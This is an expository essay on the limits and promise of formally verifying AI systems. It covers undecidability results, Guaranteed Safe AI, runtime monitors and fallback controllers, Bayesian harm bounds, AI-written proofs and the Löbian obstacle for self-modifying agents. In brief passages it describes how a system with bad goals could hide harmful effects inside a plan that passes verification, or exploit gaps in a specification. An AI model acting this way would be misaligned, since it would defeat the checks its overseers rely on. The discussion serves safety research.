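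If a program only has to be safe for its first T steps, a verifier can check this by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no verifier that is always right can take substantially fewer steps for every program. The proof uses a program that runs the verifier on its own code, makes a bad transfer if the result is "safe", and does nothing if the result is "unsafe". If the verifier returns a result early enough for the program to act on it within the T steps, that result is wrong, so a verifier that is always right must run for roughly T steps on this program. Pérez-Acle tested eight verifiers against such programs, with limits of 8 to 1,024 steps, and only the one that ran the program for the full time was right.

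### One system, and systems built to be provable

Rice's theorem does not apply to a single program with no inputs to vary. One of two trivial algorithms, "always print yes" or "always print no", correctly answers any given yes-or-no question about it, but it is difficult to find out which one.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) nevertheless argues from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave undecidably and unpredictably. This is partly right, but a system that can compute anything may be unpredictable in some respects and provably safe in others. A Python interpreter, for example, can run any program, and no algorithm can predict for every input whether the interpreter will stop. But if the interpreter has no connection to the ledger, it is easy to prove that it will never make a payment.

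Melo and colleagues propose building systems from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, combined only by operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way would provably have the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. Halting can be guaranteed this way, since a finite stack of layers halts if each layer does.

Großmann observes that aligned systems can form a harmful collective, so combining them may not preserve alignment. For example, one bank agent might open accounts for anybody who passes an identity check, while another waives further checks for anybody who already has an account. Each may be harmless on its own, but together they could let a swindler through. To use the method of Melo and colleagues, the bank would need to know which combinations preserve safety, and nobody has a list of these for the harm claim.

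Their other proposal is a filter. A "judge" function examines each output, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless one that the judge accepts. The outputs are then certain to satisfy the judge, as long as the network and the judge both halt. The few lines of code that guard the frozen accounts work this way, and the same method applies to any rule that a program can check. Melo and colleagues accept that the main difficulty is defining the judge. For fraud, the judge would have to be a program that recognises fraud, which the bank did not have.

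### Verifiers that may answer "unknown"

A verifier can avoid Rice's theorem by sometimes returning no verdict. Pérez-Acle describes a gatekeeper that must admit every program in a set O, must refuse every program outside a permitted set P, and may admit or refuse the rest. It needs only a checkable set A with O ⊆ A ⊆ P. The Linux kernel uses such a gatekeeper for small extension programs called eBPF. It admits those it can prove safe and rejects all others, including some that are safe.

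Every sound, checkable rulebook rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle defines a checkable rulebook as a finite set of rules under which every admitted program has a finite certificate that a machine can check in finite time. Given any sound rulebook of this kind, he constructs a program q that searches for a certificate of its own safety and makes an unapproved transfer if it finds one. If a certificate existed, q would be unsafe and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program, which a sound rulebook cannot do. No certificate exists, then, so q searches forever and never makes the transfer, which means it is safe even though the rulebook cannot admit it.

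The last few sentences of that argument prove that q is safe, assuming the rulebook is sound. So q's safety is unprovable only under the rulebook q was built against. Engineers can add a rule that admits q, but someone can then construct another safe program that the enlarged rulebook omits.

To estimate how often ordinary programs are hard to verify, Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a very simple language. Sound methods certified 98.2% of them as safe. Among 2.2 million longer random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps exposed every program known to be unsafe. He concludes that the obstacle comes from programs written to defeat the verifier, not from typical ones. Random instructions are a poor model of a trained network, so the percentages don't carry over to AI. Even a malicious AI that wrote programs like q would gain little,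 because a sound gatekeeper would refuse to run them.

The bank might instead accept a verifier that is occasionally wrong, but whether such a verifier is possible depends on how its errors are spread. Pérez-Acle notes that letting the verifier make random choices doesn't help if it must be right with a probability of at least two thirds on every program, because somebody could turn it into a verifier that is always right. Being right about most programs is a much weaker requirement, and Rice's theorem doesn't exclude it.

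### Requirements that a finite record can settle

If a program violates the requirement "never makes an unapproved transfer", anybody who watches it for long enough will see the violation. This isn't true of every requirement. Suppose the bank requires that every customer eventually get an answer. Watching can't confirm a violation, because a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer. It can't confirm compliance either, because even after a million customers have had answers, the next may wait forever.

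The same problem arises for confidentiality, which Pérez-Acle defines as requiring a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. If one report is longer than the other so far, the program may be leaking the secret or may just be running more slowly in one case. He proves that, for both requirements, no set of checkable rules can list exactly the programs that comply or exactly those that don't.

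More generally, a rulebook can cover exactly the programs that meet a requirement about visible behaviour only if some finite record of events proves that a program meets it. "Sends its plan to the auditor before doing anything else" is such a requirement, because nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. Pérez-Acle sensibly recommends phrasing rules this way where possible, but that doesn't help much with the bank's main worry, which is what the program will do after the auditor has its plan.

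### Systems that rewrite themselves

Suppose a program can replace itself with a successor, but the upgrade process has a fault. The successor handles its first request exactly as the old program would, then makes an unapproved transfer if it has returned an answer. A program that runs M on w internally and then refuses every request is safe whether or not M halts, because it never makes a transfer. Its successor, however, makes an unapproved transfer if and only if M halts on w. No algorithm can decide this for every M and w, so no algorithm can always predict whether a program's successor will be safe, even when the program itself is known to be safe.

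The same argument works for any upgrade process that makes at least one safe program unsafe and leaves the idle program safe, as long as the successor's behaviour depends only on what the old program does. A proof about the current version of a system therefore doesn't automatically cover the next version.

The bank can still require a new proof for each successor and reject any without one, though this may slow upgrades or block good ones. It doesn't need a second, more capable AI to judge the successors, because a proof checker can be short enough for people to verify. Löb's theorem creates a difficulty if the system itself has to trust its successor's reasoning.

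### Recent theorems that depend on their definitions

The results of Turing, Rice, Gödel and Chaitin are long established. Applying them to AI requires defining words such as "safe", and the conclusions sometimes depend mostly on those definitions. The papers by Agarwal and Pérez-Acle are also preprints that have not been peer reviewed, whereas Melo and colleagues published theirs in *Scientific Reports*.

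Agarwal calls the conflict between soundness, completeness and speed a trilemma because a verifier can have any two of them, but not all three. A verifier is fast if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system. For instance, a verifier can be complete and fast by certifying every system. Each system has an alignment score between 0 and 1, and counts as aligned if the score is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance.

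One half of the proof, about sound and complete verifiers, assumes that the verifier must handle ReLU networks of every size and that P ≠ NP. For Turing-complete systems, it relies on Rice's theorem instead. The other half, about sound and fast verifiers, assumes that for any finite set of inputs there are two systems that give the same outputs on all of them but have different alignment scores. Since this half doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the parameters, the trilemma for ordinary networks depends on P ≠ NP. Agarwal mistakenly claims that the trilemma would still hold if P = NP were proved.

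Even for testing from outside, Agarwal's example of two classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 shows a problem only if the tester has to choose the inputs without knowing the cutoff for alignment. A classifier counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05, so a tester who knows this can distinguish the two by trying 0.05. Without that knowledge, a sound tester with n inputs may have to reject aligned classifiers over a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, which is 0.05 for nine inputs.

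Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, a preprint, argue that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent all at once. They define the terms as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

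In the simplest version of the proof, a program runs the AI system on the program's own code to find out whether the program always stops. If the system answers "yes", the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. A safe system can't answer "yes", because that would make the answer false. So the program stops, and anyone who assumes the system is safe can prove that it does. A human can therefore solve a problem that the system can't, which means the system is not an AGI.

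The proof is correct, but it counts a system as safe only if it never makes a false claim. A system that empties customers' accounts could therefore be safe, and a single wrong sum would make a system unsafe. The definition of AGI is also very demanding, since a system is disqualified if it fails on one program built to defeat it. Humans would do no better on a program built around their own answers. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that less strict definitions might allow all three properties, and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

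They also prove a version that allows for uncertainty. For any system that always finishes and gives probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones, there is a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

Two other papers rely on Chaitin's version of incompleteness, which uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin showed that a sound formal system can't prove K(x) > n for any string x once n is large enough. If it could, a short program could search for a proof that some string x has K(x) > n, and then print x. Apart from n, this program has a fixed length, and writing n takes only about log₂ n bits, or about 30 bits when n is a billion. The short program would therefore print a string that supposedly requires a program of more than a billion bits, which is a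 contradiction.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), another preprint, uses x for a record of one interaction's input, output and policy. P(x) is the claim that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The theorem is that for large n, no sound system can prove "P(x) and K(x) > n". Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity.

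This doesn't follow, because only the second part of the statement has to be unprovable. Suppose the policy limits transfers to £200, and a customer sends £50 with a million random digits in the reference field. The record is very complex, but a single comparison proves that the transfer complies. Nobody can prove, however, that the digits can't be described much more briefly. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each interaction, and a program that checks such proofs is itself a fixed verifier.

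*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a similar unsupported inference. It calls a system aligned if the system processes acceptable prompts and blocks those its policy forbids. The paper proves that for any checker there is a truth about some forbidden prompt that the checker can't establish, and concludes that some prompts will evade any policy. But that truth is again that the prompt has no short description, which a filter doesn't need to know. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt, though useless, lets no forbidden prompt through. Vassilev's practical observation that attackers can disguise a request in endless ways is a better reason to doubt prompt filters than the theorem is.

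### Which claims the theorems exclude

| Claim | Excluded? |
|---|---|
| One verifier correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe | Yes, by Rice's theorem |
| One fixed set of sound axioms proves the safety of every safe program | Yes, by Gödel's theorem |
| One verifier quickly and correctly settles every question about every ReLU network | Yes, if P ≠ NP |
| A verifier certifies only safe programs but returns "unknown" for some of them | No |
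| Engineers build a useful system together with a proof that it meets a stated specification | No |
| Somebody proves that one existing language model meets a stated specification | No |

Undecidability and incompleteness also do not rule out a proof that an existing language model has safe goals. But nobody has defined "safe goals" for a set of parameters, so there is not yet a statement to prove.

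## Proof relative to a specification and a model of the world

Computer scientists were arguing about whether a proof can show that a program works long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the sceptical case in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). Mathematicians come to trust a theorem if it survives years in which colleagues look for mistakes in its proof, find shorter versions, teach it to students and use the theorem in their own work. De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs would never go through this process, because they are long and dull and hardly anybody would read them.

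Proof checkers address much of this objection. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. No human could read that much. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran several independent checkers and a day later certified "both the statement and the proof".

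They had to certify the statement separately because no checker can determine whether a formula in Lean expresses the Riemann hypothesis. People have to read the formula and decide. They could do so in this case because the hypothesis is short and mathematicians have discussed it for more than 160 years. A specification for a bank's payment software, by contrast, might run to hundreds of pages that only its writers have read. So even when a machine has checked every step of a proof, the worry of De Millo and colleagues still applies to the statement being proved.

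### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He held that no proof, however carefully people check it, can guarantee what a running program will do. In outline, he argued as follows:

1. A deductive proof shows what follows from definitions and axioms, so it can establish truths about abstract objects such as algorithms.
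2. A running program is a physical process, and what it does depends on the machine that runs it.
3. People can learn how a physical thing behaves only from experience, which never makes a general claim certain.
4. So no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Fetzer thought people overlooked this because they use the word "program" both for the algorithm and for the thing that runs.

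The article angered many computer scientists, and some wrote to the journal to condemn it. The logician Jon Barwise gave a calmer answer in 1989. He pointed out that the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics to the world. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also reasons about a model of the bridge. Similarly, a proof can show that if the machine behaves as the model describes, the program never pays out of a frozen account. This conditional statement can be certain even though it is uncertain whether the machine behaves that way.

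Fetzer accepted proofs of this kind, which he called relative verification. He denied only that they remove the need for evidence about the machine, so the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. The weaker that evidence is, the more his argument matters in practice. For a processor the evidence is very good, because the description of its instructions is fairly short and people test it every time they use a chip. Fetzer's argument therefore does little to weaken the proofs about seL4, whose engineers list their assumptions about the hardware. It weakens a proof about harm much more, because the model has to describe customers and swindlers as well as a processor.

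### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out the most developed plan for such proofs. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse wrote it with colleagues including Tegmark, Omohundro, Seshia, Wing and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. ARIA has supported the approach through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme.

The plan has three parts. The world model predicts the consequences of any output of the system. The safety specification states which of those consequences are acceptable. The verifier checks, relative to the world model, that the system's outputs meet the specification. In the bank, an AI agent might propose a transfer, and the verifier would work out what could happen to the customer's money. The bank would make the transfer only if every possible result met a rule such as "no account loses more than £5,000 in a day without a second signature".

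Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much trust they deserve. The lowest level for world models has no explicit model, only assumptions hidden in the training data. Higher levels are, in ascending order, learned simulators that nobody can inspect, models that human experts have audited, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws.

Guarantees also come in several strengths. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the paper from within the group that wrote it, distinguishes three kinds:

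- A yes-or-no proof shows that something never happens, for example that two subsystems never run at the same time.
- A sound bound shows that the probability of something is at most a stated number, for example that there is at most a 1% chance of a part overheating.
- A convergence proof shows only that an estimate would reach a correct bound if the computation ran for long enough. The current estimate may still be wrong, because the computation may not yet have found some of the ways the system could fail.

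Tegmark and Omohundro had gone further in 2023, starting from the premise that no system can do what is provably impossible. They wanted hardware that runs only code carrying a proof, and contracts that a secure device checks before allowing a physical action.

Andrew Dickson, who wrote the sceptical post *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, complained that such researchers believe they can "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex systems in the physical world. He would not have objected to rough estimates of failure rates. The defence is that this is a false choice, since a proved upper bound of 1% is neither certainty of success nor a rough estimate. This is a good answer for the 2024 paper, but it gives up much of what Tegmark and Omohundro promised.

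### Whether the model has to match the world

Dickson's main objection is the same as Fetzer's, but applied to a much larger model. He argues that any guarantee will hold only for "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He adds that the proof would need detailed data about the world's present state, which nobody has. The defence treats his post and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, as the two most substantial critiques of the approach.

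The defence is that the model will differ from the world, but it doesn't have to be exact as long as it errs only by allowing things that can't really happen. Let F(s) be the set of situations that can really follow situation s, and M(s) the set that the model allows. The model is a sound over-approximation if F(s) ⊆ M(s) for every s. A proof that nothing the model allows leads to disaster then covers everything that can really happen.

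For example, suppose the bank lets each account make at most five transfers a day of at most £200 each. Its model can treat every customer as a possible victim and every transfer as possibly fraudulent, without predicting who will be fooled. Even so, no account can lose more than £1,000 a day through transfers. This model is non-deterministic, meaning that it lists what may happen without giving probabilities. A model can also combine non-determinism with probability by allowing a range of probabilities. If between 0.1% and 2% of transfers are fraudulent, the verifier uses whichever figure in that range gives the worst result.

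This also answers much of the objection about the world's present state. The bank doesn't need to know which customers a swindler is calling this morning, because the bound holds whoever they are. It would need that information to predict exactly which accounts will lose money.

It is hard to show that a model is an over-approximation. The bank's model leaves out a swindler who persuades a customer to hand over a bank card, and the customer may then lose far more than £1,000. Non-determinism allows for unknown values of the things a model includes, but not for things that nobody thought to include. In 1960 an American early-warning system in Greenland reported a missile attack when its radar picked up the rising moon, which its designers had not thought about. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith used this case in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to show that a system can work exactly as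 its designers specified and still fail.

A designer can add possibilities to the model to be safe, but the check may then reject acceptable actions. If the bank's model allows that any transfer might ruin a customer, no transfer will pass. A useful model has to rule some possibilities out, and the bank needs evidence for each one it rules out.

Omohundro thinks science already supplies much of this evidence. Dickson objected that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of formal rules. Omohundro replied that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Others in the same discussion answered that engineers don't derive those models from fundamental physics. They use different approximations for optical fibres and for friction, chosen partly by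 experiment. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict the forms of ice that appear under pressure.

The critics have the stronger argument. Even if the fundamental laws are complete, nobody can calculate a customer's behaviour from them, so a verifier's model must rest on observation. One of the defence's own examples shows this. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, where the hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers represented the rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But the defence acknowledges that nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber.

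### Short horizons and monitoring

Because a model's errors tend to grow the further ahead it predicts, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest guarantees that last for a limited time. When a guarantee expires, the operators must verify the system again or switch it to a safe mode. Dickson had predicted that guarantees would cover only short periods and considered this a serious weakness. One reply is that short guarantees can be useful if the system can always return to safety.

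The black-box simplex architecture has two controllers. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. At each moment, the verifier has to show only that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next couple of steps, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. If the verifier can't show this, the cautious controller takes over.

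A runtime monitor is a further safeguard. It compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches the system to more cautious behaviour when the two differ. If the bank's model assumes that at most 2% of transfers are fraudulent and customers report 5%, the bank knows its model is wrong and can stop automatic transfers.

Both safeguards work well for a machine such as an aircraft, because instruments can measure its state many times a second. They work less well when harm takes time to appear or when nobody can undo it. Customers may not notice a fraud for weeks, and by then the monitor will have let thousands of similar transfers through. The cautious controller also needs a safe state to return to, which it has only while the bank can still reverse the transfers (for example, a day).

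The defence is right that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that Guaranteed Safe AI has the advantage of writing them down so that other people can examine and correct them. But people can't write down an assumption they don't know they are making, as in the moon example.

### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model would not determine which outcomes count as harm. Synthetic DNA is a standard example in this debate. Suppose a laboratory machine makes DNA to order, and its owners want a proof that it will never make anything dangerous.

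The owners could prove that the machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. That is a program claim, and a short piece of code can check the list. But a new sequence could be dangerous without resembling anything on it. To prove that a permitted sequence harms nobody, the owners would have to state every way in which DNA might damage a human body, directly or through other organisms, and then rule out each one for that sequence. Biologists can't supply such a statement. The owners could instead permit only sequences that experts have already approved, and it would be easy to prove that the machine obeys this rule, but then it couldn't be used to develop new medicines.

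A conservative world model makes the problem worse. Biologists know little about the effects of most new sequences, so a sound model would have to treat almost all of them as possibly harmful, and the verifier would reject them.

Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI point to areas such as passenger aviation and railways, where useful applications are possible now or soon. Engineers in these areas have long agreed on what counts as a failure, for instance two trains on the same stretch of track. The defenders also propose that society choose the specifications through collective deliberation, so that the choice doesn't depend on one company's judgement. Deliberation could settle a disagreement about values, such as how much risk of fraud customers should bear, but it couldn't fill a gap in knowledge, such as which new DNA sequences are dangerous.

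### A bound on harm when the true world model is unknown

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues explored a way to avoid choosing a single world model. In their approach, a system assigns probabilities to a collection of theories about the world and updates them by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Before each action, it calculates an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is.

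Let q(T) be the current probability of theory T, and h(T) the probability that the proposed action causes harm if T is true. The system multiplies the two for every theory and finds the largest product, m. The product is large only if T is plausible and harm is likely if T is true.

The true theory, T*, is one of those in the collection, so q(T*) · h(T*) is at most m. Dividing by q(T*) gives

h(T*) ≤ m / q(T*)

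The system can't use this directly, because it can't look up q(T*) without knowing which theory is true. But the true theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its probability. Let w be the probability it had at the start. For any small number δ, the chance that q(T*) ever falls below δw is at most δ. The reason is the same as in fair gambling. Somebody who bets against the truth at fair odds has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever multiplying their stake by twenty. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

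h(T*) ≤ m / (δw)

Suppose the true theory started with a probability of at least 0.1, δ is 0.05, and the largest product is one in a million. Then δw is 0.005, and the probability of harm is at most one in 5,000. The bank could refuse any action for which this limit is too high.

The theorem doesn't require future data to resemble past data, which is useful when fraudsters keep changing their methods. Bengio and colleagues also prove a result for the easier case in which the data are drawn independently from an unchanging source. In that case, the evidence eventually identifies the true theory, and the theory with the largest product no longer understates the danger. The result doesn't specify in advance how much data is enough.

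The assumptions are demanding. The collection must include the true theory, and the system needs a lower limit on that theory's starting probability. If the collection is so large that the true theory started with a probability of one in a million, the limit in the example comes to 20, which is useless because probabilities never exceed 1. The system must also calculate the probabilities exactly. For any realistic collection it would have to approximate them, perhaps with a neural network, and the theorem doesn't cover approximation errors. Finally, every theory must come with a definition of harm. The method allows for uncertainty about which world model is right, but it doesn't help the bank decide what to count as harm.

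The limit also applies to each action separately. If the bank makes fifty million transfers a day and each has a one-in-5,000 chance of causing harm, the bank should expect about 10,000 harmful transfers a day.

### Proofs that AI systems write

For decades, the usual practical objection to verification was that experts took years to verify a single program. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) argued that AI would remove this obstacle. An AI model may produce nonsense, but a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the model can try again.

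Less than a year later, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification firm, tested this on a large scale. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that many other programs use). All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests such libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes.

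RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned the existing fuzz tests, which check for crashes only on the inputs tried, into mathematical specifications that the code not crash on any permitted input. Claude then wrote proofs about the compiled machine code, and a separate tool, Rocq, checked them. When Claude found a bug, it corrected the code and wrote a new proof for the corrected version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of fuzzing had missed it.

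The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives their total length, while Keles (2026) mentions a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Either is far more than people could read.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled RISC-V processor with a modelled version of Linux. They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. RBC-Ukraine adds that the guarantees cover only programs that do one thing at a time and contain all the code they need.

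Keles points out that proofs about source code have to assume that the compiler translates it into machine code correctly, and compilers have many bugs. Proofs about the machine code itself don't need this assumption, an advantage that bears on Fetzer's argument. They still need accurate models of the processor and of Linux, which Keles considers a large amount to take on trust.

Such assumptions can fail, as a programmer found when testing a verified implementation of zlib, a widely used compression library. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing the implementation and finding a buffer overflow (a write beyond the memory set aside for it) in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which the verified program depends. According to jmason.ie, a blog that quotes the post, 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code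 and two bugs outside what the proofs covered. A user of the whole program could still have run into either bug.

### Why cheaper proofs make specifications more important

Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided the problem of writing specifications. Their requirement, that a program not crash, is almost the same for every program, and the fuzz tests already contained the details. But an image decoder can meet this requirement and still display the wrong picture. Somebody has to define the right picture for every possible file before anyone can prove that the decoder displays it.

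Specifications can also be too weak without anyone noticing. Suppose the bank asks for a program that sorts transfers by date, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. This specification is easy to fix by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same transfers as the input, but nobody knows what to add to a specification of "refuses fraudulent transfers" to make it complete.

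Another experiment at Anthropic suggests how much a good specification helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the code of four open-source projects with 21 known logic bugs. A logic bug violates a rule that the program should follow, often one that nobody has written down. In one method, the model attempted informal proofs that the code was correct. It found 8 of the 21 bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules.

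The gap probably overstates the effect. The researchers already knew about each bug, so they could supply the rule it broke, which is a strong hint about where to look. A bank checking its own software would have to write down hundreds of rules without knowing which mattered. The proofs were also informal, so no checker confirmed them. But the experiment suggests that, for this model, finding out what the code was supposed to do was harder than checking whether the code did it.

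People who verify software professionally have come to the same view. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, so they have an interest in making this claim, but their examples don't depend on that interest. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had an AI model formalise a piece of software and got 16 sets of corrections from a few short prompts. They write that the bugs were real, but that finding them doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct.

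Keles argues that when verification took years, researchers staked their reputations on each project, and other experts examined what they had actually proved. This was much like the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs would never have. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and nobody can examine so many specifications in the same way. He therefore wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified".

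He also expects specifications to be harder to write for software that is closer to its users. He compares software to a car, where the engine has a well-defined job but no formula describes a comfortable seat. In the bank, the ledger is like the engine, because every sum must balance. Whether a refusal treats a customer fairly is more like the comfort of the seat.

An AI system that writes its own plans and proofs adds another danger. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI worry that a highly intelligent system could hide harmful effects inside a plan that passes verification. A checker would catch every violation of the specification but miss harm that the specification doesn't cover, and a system with bad goals would have a reason to look for such harm.

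### Proofs about the code around a network

None of the 123 libraries is a neural network, and success with ordinary code doesn't automatically carry over to networks. Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross, who worked on the proofs with Anthropic, had also worked on the compact proofs about small transformers. Programmers write code in parts with separate purposes, so a proof can deal with one part at a time. In the transformers, the researchers first had to discover what the parts were.

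The software that runs a network, however, is ordinary code, and people can verify it. The bank could prove that this software never crashes, keeps each customer's data separate and carries out the network's arithmetic exactly as the parameter file specifies. The verified software will still approve a fraudulent transfer if the parameters lead to that decision.

FlashProve shows that this kind of proof can be strong yet have little to do with safety. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic researchers and several partners built the system to prove that a particular language model produced a particular reply. A customer could use it to check that a provider hasn't secretly substituted a cheaper model, and an outside evaluator could confirm that the model it tested is the one in use. The team tried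 it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, thousands of times more than the largest image classifiers in the verification competition. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) took about 17 seconds.

FlashProve can handle such a large model because it verifies a single completed calculation. The proof doesn't show what the model would do with a different request, or whether the reply was true or harmless. It would be just as valid if the reply contained instructions for emptying somebody's account. Even the guarantee about that one calculation is incomplete, because the team doesn't promise that the published paper, the protocol they proved correct in Lean and the code that runs all match.

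Guaranteed Safe AI tries to make this limitation useful. Its verifier can check each action the network proposes before it is carried out, without trusting the network, so nobody needs a proof about the network's parameters or goals. At the bank, the verifier would block every transfer that breaks the rules, whatever the agent's goals. An agent with bad goals could still make any harmful transfer that the rules allow.

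## Theorems about ideal agents and their application to trained systems

Blocking bad transfers is easier than ruling out bad goals, because a proof about goals has to be about the agent itself. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that developed largely around MIRI, try to prove that any agent meeting certain conditions will behave in a certain way. The agent in such a theorem is a mathematical object, such as a rule that determines the next action from everything observed so far. The theorem therefore applies to a neural network, a written program or a person, as long as the conditions hold.

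*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) motivates this research by arguing that a system smarter than humans could probably develop its own tools and strategies for gaining control, so people need to be careful before they build one. Older theories of rational action offer limited help. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that these theories treat the agent as if it stood outside its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on. A real agent therefore has to reason about itself, and its model of the world has to fit inside that world.

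### Why an agent that relies on proof cannot trust its successor

Suppose the bank's agent makes a transfer, or takes any other action, only if it has proved from the axioms of a theory T that the action is safe. T includes ordinary arithmetic and a description of the bank, and "safe" has an exact definition. Replacing itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule is also an action, so the agent must first prove that the successor will make only safe transfers.

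If the agent could foresee every transfer, it could check them one by one. But a more capable successor is useful because it finds plans that its predecessor would have missed. The Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, therefore requires that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. The agent has to argue in general terms:

1. The successor makes a transfer only if T proves that the transfer is safe.
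2. If T proves that a transfer is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every transfer the successor makes is safe.

The first line follows from the successor's code. The agent has to prove the second line in T, and already relying on T does not give it that proof. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves p, then p" only when T can prove p itself.

To see why, let p be any statement at all, such as "sending every customer's savings abroad is safe", and suppose that T proves "if T proves p, then p". Gödel's methods allow us to write a sentence S that amounts to "if T proves S, then p". T can then reason as follows:

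1. Suppose T proves S. A machine can check that proof, so T also proves that T proves S. Combining this with S, T proves p.
2. So if T proves S, then T proves p. By our supposition, p is then true.
3. So if T proves S, then p. This is exactly what S states, so T has now proved S.
4. T can confirm that it has proved S. Combining this with S, it proves p.

If T could prove the second line of the agent's argument for every transfer, it would therefore prove that every transfer is safe, and the agent would approve them all. An agent with a sound theory can't complete the argument. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It uses "tiling" for agents that approve building agents very like themselves, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

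The obstacle limits what the agent can prove, but the bank's engineers can add the axiom "whatever T proves is true" and prove in this stronger theory that the successor is safe. They can also demand a proof with every upgrade, as Amin proposes for self-modifying systems in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. This requirement doesn't help if the agent has to decide for itself whether to trust a new checker.

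### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ with the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can prove that a successor using T₉₉ is safe. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because no theory has to prove its own soundness. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and an agent left with T₀ can't approve any further successor. A system that started with T₁₀₀ and rewrote itself a thousand times a day would reach T₀ in under three hours.

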